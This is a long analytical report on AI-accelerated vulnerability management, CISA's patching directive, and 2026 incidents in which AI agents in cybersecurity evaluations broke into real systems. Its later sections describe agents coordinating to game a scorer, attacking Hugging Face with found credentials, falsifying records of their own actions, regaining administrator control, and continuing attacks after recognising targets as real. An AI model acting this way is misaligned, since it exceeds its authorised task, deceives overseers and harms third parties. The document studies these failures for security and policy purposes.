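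Pre-authorised containment means deciding before an attack what staff or software may shut off without further approval. The Hacker News cites an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes in 2025, the time criminals take to move from the first machine they enter to another. It compares this with the 30 days that the payment card industry's security standard allows for fixing a critical flaw, and calls this a gap of 1,000 to 1. The two numbers measure different things, since breakout time starts only after an attacker is inside. The 29-minute figure is a better argument for containment, because few companies could find the right executive and get a decision in that time.

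### VulnOps and its first problem

VulnOps, or vulnerability operations, is a permanent team that continuously finds and fixes vulnerabilities with automated tools. Evron, Adkins and Schneier introduced the idea in October 2025. The name is modelled on DevOps, in which the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for frequent, automated releases. A VulnOps team searches the organisation's own code and the software it buys, and builds the automated process for fixing what it finds.

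A finding might pass through five stages. An agent reports a suspected flaw, and a separate tool tries to reproduce it. The team then checks whether the affected system is exposed and how much damage an attacker could do. The system's owner applies a patch or a temporary block, and the team repeats the original test to confirm that the flaw is gone.

The middle stages are difficult because there are so many findings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Frontier Ready Cybersecurity*, which describes its follow-up programme, reports that scans of just 12% of one large company's systems produced more than 4,500 findings in six weeks, including more than 1,400 of critical or high severity. That is about 233 serious findings a week. If each takes an hour to check, checking alone would occupy almost six full-time people. If the rest of the company's systems were similar, a full scan would produce about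 37,500 findings.

The CSA now says that "absorption" has replaced discovery as the main constraint. Its original briefing had already told teams to design VulnOps around triage from the start. In the CSA survey, more than half of respondents said their main problem when investigating a suspected risk was telling real threats from harmless findings. A company that buys a scanner before planning its triage will have more findings to sort through without being better protected.

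### One flaw in two processes

Suppose a supplier discloses a critical flaw in its file-transfer software and releases a patch the same day. A company runs the software on 14 servers, three of which accept connections from the internet. The timings below are invented.

| After disclosure | Quarterly process | Continuous process |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The supplier's notice reaches a shared mailbox | A tool matches the notice to the inventory and alerts the servers' owner |
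| Hour 2 | No action | The engineer on duty blocks outside access to the three exposed servers, as a standing rule allows |
| Day 1 | No action | The team tests the patch, installs it on the three servers, rescans them, searches their logs for intruders and restores access |
| Day 3 | No action | The team finishes the other 11 servers |
| Day 6 | A scan finds 13 of the 14 servers, and security opens a ticket | The owner closes the ticket after a final rescan |
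| Day 20 | The infrastructure team asks whether the flaw matters enough to interrupt customers | |
| Day 75 | Staff patch 13 servers in the quarterly maintenance session and close the ticket | |

If attacks begin on day 2, the quarterly process leaves 13 servers vulnerable for 73 days. The fourteenth, which was missing from the inventory, stays vulnerable indefinitely. Under the continuous process, the three exposed servers are safe before the attacks start, and the internal servers stay vulnerable for one more day to anyone already inside the network.

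Most of the time saved was waiting time. Testing and installing the patch may take staff no longer in the quarterly process than in the continuous one. The faster company's main advantages are a better inventory, a named owner and permission to act, none of which requires frontier AI. This supports Martin Riley's advice to do familiar things faster and better.

Under the new process, though, customers can't transfer files while access is closed, so managers have to agree beforehand how much disruption they will accept. For a shop, the disruption might mean a day of lost orders. A hospital that uses the same software to send scans between departments may need another way to send them before it can let engineers close access.

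Fast patching also has a limit, because attacks sometimes begin before a vulnerability is disclosed. Patching the servers would not remove an intruder who had already entered, so searching the logs matters as much as patching.

### How the plan treats the rival views

Evron and colleagues had to persuade both readers who thought Mythos would overwhelm all defences and readers who thought it was marketing. SANS calls the model "a further step change" but says it followed a year of similar advances. In June 2025, an automated system called XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where people report flaws for rewards. That August, entrants in a US government contest used AI to find 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code within four hours. By early 2026, Linux kernel maintainers were receiving ten vulnerability reports a week, up from two.

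Mogull told IT Brew that people with more expertise could already get similar results from other models. A CISO can therefore think Anthropic exaggerated how exclusive Mythos was and still follow the plan. Later evidence about one model is also less likely to undermine the briefing. The briefing predicted that open-weight models would reach comparable offensive ability within six months to a year, and by autumn Nathan Lambert considered GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos.

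The briefing is less careful with Anthropic's figures. It repeats the Firefox test results without independent confirmation, although the test was easier than attacking the real browser. Without these figures, security teams still have reason to do an inventory or a rescan, but less reason to start this week.

The thirteenth risk in the register is "AI Hype and Confusion Causing Systematic Inaction". This handles the dispute cleverly, because a CISO can record it as a risk without deciding who is right. Executives who hear one expert predict disaster and another dismiss it may well put off acting. But hype can also cause hasty action, such as buying an AI scanner for a company that can't fix the flaws it already knows about.

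Mogull attributes much of practitioners' scepticism to bad experiences with earlier, weaker models, and he thinks demonstrations are more persuasive than arguments. Two days after the briefing came out, SANS held a demonstration in which instructors used current models to look for flaws in real code. Even if a tool finds flaws in a demonstration, a company still can't tell from it how many false reports it would have to deal with over a year.

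Security Boulevard's *The Vuln Surge is Coming* (2026) praises the briefing's cold, rational approach and contrasts it with the "existential fear" in much of the discussion of Mythos. The briefing's plan deals with attacks on organisations. It doesn't answer the existential position, because inventories and patching schedules have no bearing on whether humanity could lose control of AI. The CSA seems to accept that these are separate problems, since its foundation also runs a project on catastrophic AI risk.

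### Where the actions conflict

Faster patching conflicts with a common defence against poisoned updates. Attackers sometimes break into a software project and hide malicious code in its next release. Many companies therefore wait several days before installing new versions, hoping someone else will discover the problem first. But a company that always waits leaves known flaws open in the meantime.

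A company deciding whether to install an update immediately or wait a week can compare the risks of each. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the release is poisoned and that somebody will discover this within the week, and a 5% chance that an exposed server with a known critical flaw will be attacked in that time. If either event would do equal damage, waiting is 50 times as dangerous as patching immediately. If the update fixes no security flaw, waiting a week does almost no harm, so the company should wait. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to know, but a single waiting period for every update is clearly a bad rule.

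Evron and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and call for nuanced policy, but they leave most of the details to the reader. A sensible policy would have a fast route for fixes to exposed, serious flaws and a slower one for everything else. Containment also helps, because a company that has blocked access to a server has time to examine the patch before installing it.

Defensive agents create a second conflict, between deploying them quickly and securing them first. A code-reviewing agent reads whatever is in the repository, including instructions an attacker may have planted there. If the agent can also change code or use passwords, the attacker may be able to act through it. The briefing rightly lists unmanaged agents as a critical risk and recommends controls on them, but each control takes time to set up, and the briefing also tells companies to start using agents this week. It is probably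 safest to begin with agents that can read code but not change anything.

### Who does the work

In the briefing, Evron and colleagues compare the task with the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. They want a coordinated effort like the one that let the industry meet that deadline. The example is encouraging, but Y2K involved a known type of flaw, a fixed date and no adversary. The extra staff were no longer needed once the date had passed, whereas AI models will keep finding flaws and attackers will adapt to whatever defenders do.

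Security teams were already tired, and they now receive more vulnerability reports. They also have more software to protect, because companies ship more code when their programmers use AI. Evron and colleagues admit that "we cannot outwork machine-speed threats" and tell CISOs to prepare for burnout by automating, dropping less important work and asking for more staff and reserve money. Mogull also recommends hiring contract workers.

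Their advice would help an individual company more than the industry as a whole. If many companies look for contractors during the same surge, they will compete for the same people, and incident responders were already strained in October. Newcomers also need time to learn which systems they can safely interrupt. Dropping low-value work is more dependable, though executives must accept in writing that some tasks will not be done.

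Automation may save less effort than suggested by the briefing, which says that using a coding agent is now easier than using Excel because it requires only English. That may be true of asking an agent to find a flaw, but checking its answer still takes someone who understands the program, as curl's maintainers found when most of a scanner's supposed vulnerabilities turned out to be ordinary bugs.

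Small organisations have the least chance of meeting the timetable. A dental practice with one part-time IT contractor can't run a VulnOps team, and most small software projects never had early access to Mythos. The briefing uses Wendy Nather's term "cyber poverty line" for the level below which an organisation can't afford adequate security. It recommends that organisations below that line rely on basic measures and on groups that share warnings and help within an industry or country. It also acknowledges that some deadlines will be unrealistic for some organisations, depending on their size, complexity and budget.

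Shared warnings are of limited use to someone with no time to act on them. Automatic updates, a second proof of identity at login and software maintained by a large cloud provider would help the dental practice more than most of the 11 actions. Much of the practice's safety would then depend on whether its suppliers follow the plan.

### CISA's deadlines

On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the change to AI, which increases the number of flaws people find and shortens the time available to fix them. The directive doesn't bind companies, but CISA's acting director strongly encouraged them to adopt similar policies.

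According to Ground News' summary, *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems*, the directive gave agencies 60 days to update their policies and 180 days to meet the full timelines. The second deadline fell on 7 December, counting from the day of issue. Agencies have three days to fix critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting. By comparison, the payment card standard gives shops 30 days to fix a critical flaw.

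IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that agencies must also carry out forensic checks after patching. In the file-transfer example, staff would search for intruders who got in before the patch. The requirement is valuable, but it adds work when staff are busiest.

CISA and the briefing both treat severity scores alone as a poor guide to what to fix first. A flaw with a score of 7 on an exposed server that criminals are attacking deserves attention before a flaw with a score of 9.8 on an isolated test machine. CISA's directive sets enforceable deadlines for one part of the job. The briefing also covers network design, staffing and AI agents, but it isn't binding.

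Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero questioned whether agencies could keep up a three-day pace. The Hacker News similarly complains that the directive specifies what agencies should fix first but not how to get the responsible team to do it. A deadline can still help, because it gives a CISO a reason to demand authority, which a voluntary briefing can't do.

Deferring low-risk flaws can still be dangerous. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, Alspach (2026) quotes Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros, who warns that attackers can use AI to chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. One flaw might reveal a username, a second might let the attacker log in with it, and a third might grant administrator privileges. A team that assesses each flaw separately could defer all three. Giglio recommends examining the whole path an attacker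 could take, and using AI for that too. No team could fix every minor flaw, so it makes sense to look for the ones that complete a path to something valuable.

### What organisations have changed

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* reports that more than 500 people took part in a session on Mythos readiness. That attendance is evidence of interest in the programme, but it doesn't show what participants did afterwards.

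Alspach's article, from October, gives a better picture of the first six months. Jason Lewkowicz of the consultancy Accenture said that at first about 80% of his conversations with clients were about patching faster, and that later about 80% were about rethinking their whole approach. Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security saw the most progress in deciding which exposures matter. Others said boards had started to listen, but they also described large differences between organisations and familiar obstacles to fixing flaws quickly. All of these people sell security services, and the percentages are impressions, but they had little to gain by admitting that their clients were struggling to fix flaws.

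Estimates of how quickly companies fix security flaws vary widely. Most respondents to the CSA survey said they close critical and high-severity flaws within one to seven days, while The Hacker News cites unnamed research that puts the average for such flaws in applications at 55 days. Both figures can be true because a few very slow fixes can greatly raise an average. For example, if a company fixes nine flaws in three days each and a tenth in 520 days, its average is about 55 days.

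Companies also mean different things by "closed". Vicarius' *Exposed and Unfixed* (2026), a survey of IT and security leaders in the US and Britain, found that only half of organisations require a rescan or automatic check before they close a vulnerability. Others may close it when somebody creates a ticket or formally accepts the risk. Only 25% start an automated fix directly from their security platform when they find a critical flaw. Vicarius sells software for fixing vulnerabilities, so it benefits from these findings, but they are a good reason to distrust self-reported patch times.

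The CSA survey suggests that speed matters. Nearly all the organisations that took four to seven days to fix flaws had suffered an incident in the past year involving a flaw they already knew about, and the rate was much lower among those that took one to three days. Faster fixing may have prevented some incidents. Well-run companies may also both fix flaws faster and have better defences in general, in which case faster patching alone would achieve less. The survey came out on 3 June, less than two months after the briefing, so it is better as a baseline than as a test of the programme.

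By November, the backlog was still growing at many large companies. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises were closing or setting aside unverified findings. Without checking a finding, a company can't tell whether it has dismissed a false alarm or a vulnerability that an attacker could use.

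None of these surveys compares patch times or losses before and after an organisation adopted the programme, so they can't show whether it works. Their results are consistent with companies getting better at finding and ranking flaws but not much better at fixing them. Federal agencies could provide a clearer test, because they share a deadline and CISA can ask them all for the same records. To be useful, those records would have to count unfixed flaws as well as fixed ones.

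## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. The plans that security teams made after Mythos had mostly assumed a human attacker using AI. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

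### A test that many agents couldn't pass

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark on which Mythos had far outscored its predecessor. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and was told to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using them to hack. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

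Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave an attacker no way to reach the flag. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 that used the main message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

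Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, though OpenAI's report largely describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had already calculated.

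On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day. They ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

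Three days later, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had notified law enforcement. It didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either. On 19 July, an alert led its staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

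The account of the agents' motives has serious limits. OpenAI chose the period, agreed seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on its premises and couldn't run the research model themselves. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they worry that it may have played down the agents' deception and exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

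### Claude's intrusions and AISI's failed attacks

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

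In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised each time that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model broke into a third company and stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

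AISI had a similar problem in late July, which it disclosed in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given agents open internet access and disabled some safeguards while testing them on two hacking challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2026).

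The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were real intrusions, while AISI's agents made real attempts that failed. The July incidents are evidence of what agents may do without being asked, which is harder to measure than what they can do when asked, so they aren't comparable to AISI's Zero Energy tests, which showed the latter. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, comes from two unusually permissive tests and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

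### Systems that went beyond their task

The best evidence for the existential position is that many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

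Although their tasks differed, the agents also sought much the same things: internet access, login credentials and control of shared machines. The idea of instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behavior, which here appeared in trained systems rather than in a mathematical model of ideal ones. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common during the training that contributed to the research model, because training sometimes rewarded them. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded.

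If this reading is right, more capable agents will probably attempt more ambitious actions outside their instructions, begin to hide from people as well as automated scorers, and keep their access after a task ends.

Some of what happened fits this reading poorly. The agents went to extraordinary lengths, but only to pass a test. They learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, and did so in at least 96 records. But the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments whose stated aim was to fool the scorer, and there was little sign of agents trying to deceive people. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result, whereas instrumental convergence usually predicts that a system will avoid being stopped. A defender of the theory could answer that these agents were protecting the group's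 progress instead of their own, but that would be an explanation made after the event, not a prediction.

A few agents also held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be social engineering.

The existential-threat view would lose support if newer models, given similar opportunities and no sign that anyone was watching, reliably stopped before going beyond their task. Anthropic's newest model did stop, but in a single run and only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

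### Bad tests and talk of "rogue" machines

A sceptic can point out that every one of these incidents happened in a hacking test with safeguards turned off. Anthropic gave its models false information about where they were. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, didn't explicitly tell them what they were forbidden to do there. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. The systems were still trying to score well on their tests, so calling them "rogue" wrongly suggests that they had turned against their makers. LeCun blames the year's break-ins on poor oversight and badly designed containment, which fits much of this evidence.

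On this view, such incidents should become rare once tests are properly built and the usual safeguards are on. Preliminary experiments by OpenAI offer some support for this. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in the customer versions.

Companies now run so many agents that a reduction of that size would still leave a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of agents misbehave without these measures and 0.05% with them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August, so the number misbehaving would fall from 1,500 to 15. That is a great improvement, but one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials and pass them to the others.

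The agents' own statements are also hard to reconcile with the sceptical reading. Wijk and colleagues found agents stating that they had no authority to touch Hugging Face. Before that finding, in late July, Fortune (2026) had made the reasonable guess that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The behaviour also began before the hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Four days later, another left a note asking other agents for a missing protein database.

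It is hard to believe that the break-in by OpenAI's agents was a publicity stunt, although some commentators suspected one, according to Pinsent Masons. OpenAI could have advertised a powerful model in a less embarrassing way. The victim went to the police, and OpenAI's own report describes warnings that its staff failed to act on.

The strongest evidence against the view that AI capability is overstated would be agents breaking into real systems in ordinary use, when they had working safeguards, a task they could complete and clear instructions about its limits.

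### Failures of containment

The operational view starts from OpenAI's missed chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the internal software service, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July, but those in charge of incident response hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating with one another. These missed warnings are the main finding of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

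The other cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's misconfiguration went unnoticed for about three months. The company says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended the tests. The technology writer Jungco concludes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that AISI's results show what can happen when oversight doesn't keep up with agents' tools and permissions, not that agents are inherently malicious.

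If this reading is right, incidents will probably be fewer and shorter at organisations that isolate their agents, limit their permissions and can shut them down quickly, and ordinary companies that give agents broad access are likely to have incidents of their own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

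The operational view does less to explain why the agents tried to get out at all. The reason also matters for containment, because a system that searches for weaknesses is much harder to contain than one that stumbles on them. OpenAI closed one route with repairs on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another, using a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI now says that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust, and it is building several independent layers of controls. There would be serious reason to doubt that new practices can keep the risk tolerable if agents got through well-designed layers under close human supervision, or if escapes continued at the same rate after companies adopted such measures.

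### One incident, two kinds of failure

These incidents can be both configuration errors and cases of misalignment. A configuration error explains how an agent was able to reach a real company, and misalignment explains why it attacked when it could. A good case for one is therefore not a case against the other, though people often argue as if it were.

The Hugging Face break-in required both weak isolation and models that went beyond the limits of their task, so preventing either failure might have stopped it. Better isolation would probably have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, though they would still have been trying to cheat. If the models had stopped at the limits of their task, the weaknesses in OpenAI's software service would have remained an ordinary security problem.

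Anthropic's cases support the same conclusion. All three models had internet access that they weren't supposed to have, but one carried on after recognising that its target was real, one reasoned its way out of the correct conclusion, and one stopped. The shared misconfiguration can't explain those differences. The models faced different scenarios, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The evidence of misalignment is strongest in OpenAI's case, where the agents had clear instructions and discussed breaking them. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The conduct of Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence, since in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 acted on a false belief that Anthropic had encouraged, although Anthropic admits that the lengths it went to were less than ideal. Anthropic describes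 its incidents overall as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has a commercial interest in that judgement, but the judgement is defensible for Mythos 5. AISI's case is mixed, because its agents were never given a prohibition to disobey, but missing instructions don't easily explain what AISI called "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

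The two kinds of failure can also cause each other. OpenAI had unintentionally given its models some training tasks that were impossible or had loopholes. When agents got around these faults by breaking into something, training sometimes rewarded them, so they learned to do it more often. Fixing the training tasks might remove that habit, but fixing Hugging Face's security or OpenAI's network would not. This is one reason METR wants independent researchers to study how training and deployment produce the motives behind serious incidents.

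### How far the agents were from lasting power

None of this shows that the agents could have taken and kept power over people. They ran on computers that OpenAI paid for and could turn off. Most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped within a day of the attack's peak, and Hugging Face shut out the rest by cancelling their access. Hundreds of agents worked for days without finding a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main aim. To bring about the permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument, they would have needed computing power that nobody could take away, a way to stay hidden from people looking for them, and a way to turn access to computers into control over institutions. The published record does not show that they achieved any of these.

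On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the software service. OpenAI had noticed nothing for eleven days after the message board appeared. The agents' access had therefore outlasted many of the agents, though there is no evidence that they planned this. Agents that did plan it, and that tried to deceive OpenAI's staff instead of a scorer, might have lasted longer.

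It is unknown whether these agents would have gone that far. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to post-13 July records from OpenAI's own infrastructure, where the agents gained their most extensive control.

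## Where the positions conflict and what follows for decisions

After the Hugging Face break-in, some people wanted AI developers to slow down and others wanted them to build better containment. A person can want both, but the strongest versions of the three positions contradict one another. If new practices will always keep the risk tolerable, there is no existential risk. If the abilities that companies claim aren't real, organisations have little to adapt to. If AI is about to stall, nobody should expect the next generation of models to kill everyone.

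Most people who hold the operational position claim only that new practices *can* keep the risk tolerable. An engineer could agree and still expect a catastrophe, because companies in a race may skip those practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices could make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. But he thinks those choices now have to include a slower pace.

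| Pair | Compatible if | In conflict if |
|---|---|---|
| Existential and overstatement | People exaggerate what today's models can do, and the danger comes from later ones | AI can never become capable enough to threaten humanity |
| Existential and operational | New practices handle hacking and accidents but may fail, or go unused, against systems that seek power | New practices will suffice against every danger |
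| Overstatement and operational | The real abilities are smaller than advertised but still leave less time to fix flaws | The abilities aren't real |

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) combines the existential and overstatement positions. It argues that dangerous systems are remote but that developers must eventually solve the alignment problem, and it advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It based this partly on there being "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at even a technician's level. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The two positions are still compatible, but the advice to focus on more urgent harms assumed there was plenty of time, and that assumption is now harder to defend.

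Marcus thinks Mythos was oversold but still wants governments to oversee releases. These views are also consistent, because his reason for wanting oversight doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Without oversight, the public depends on the judgement of individual chief executives, and the next company to build such a model may show less restraint.

The existential and operational positions may also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. For example, two nuclear powers could misread an AI-assisted hack. If the argument is right, people who secure power grids and government networks also help protect humanity. But the paper describes mechanisms without estimating how large their effects are, so it gives little help in setting priorities.

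### Slow down, verify or prepare

Each position has a policy that suits it. People who fear extinction tend to favour slowing development, which helps if dangers are growing faster than safeguards but only delays useful products if the dangers are imaginary. Those who see a change in operations favour resilience, which helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an escaped agent. However, backups and network segmentation would do little against a system that nobody could switch off.

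Independent verification appeals to all three camps for different reasons. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. A sceptic wants someone who owns no shares in a company to check its claims, and a CISO wants to know which attacks to prepare for. The camps can therefore agree on verification more easily than on the risk, and the events of 2026 support this.

### The calls for and against a slower pace

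In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. A comment published with the statement warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

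Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that developers needed this time now. He feared, though he did not present this as a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least twenty times as much as NotPetya.

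Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take longer to secure each one, and evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and governments would seek an understanding with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thinks governments may have to exempt the companies' cooperation from competition law. He also prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed tying pauses to tests for dangerous abilities.

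*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The White House did not endorse one. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that the president blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen. A day later, he claimed that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

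*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) gives two reasons for Trump's refusal to slow AI development. He and his allies consider the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving, which is a version of the overstatement position. He also sees AI as a contest with China that the US must win. This second reason would still apply even if he came to believe the warnings, because a country that fears a technology may fear a rival's control of it more.

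Amodei shares some of that concern. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to make this a weak objection, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the dispute is about enforcement; otherwise, he believes that the benefits of AI, or his confidence in building it safely, outweigh the case for stopping even when nobody can cheat.

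Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to coordination itself. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) summarises his argument that users will avoid agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months without asking competitors to wait. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a similar view from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who treats safety as a matter of engineering rather than law. He reasons that people can control AI systems because people build them. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI built the agents that took over its own software service.

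Zuckerberg's argument is better, but it works mainly for harm that customers can see. OpenAI was running internal tests of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and nearly all of them ran on a model it didn't plan to release, so no customer could have taken their business elsewhere. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so other people would bear most of the cost of a trillion-dollar disaster.

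### What the companies paused

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the decision to an internal model that had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If so, the market doesn't reward caution as reliably as Zuckerberg expects. But OpenAI has a reason to emphasise the competitive disadvantage, because it is arguing for standards that would also bind its competitors.

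On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company moved more than 100 people from work on capabilities to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

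These are real costs for a company that, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), had listed its shares eleven days earlier and raised $81.3 billion. But six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period Amodei said developers needed, and smaller-scale research continues during the pause. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can slow down voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic has slowed down enough.

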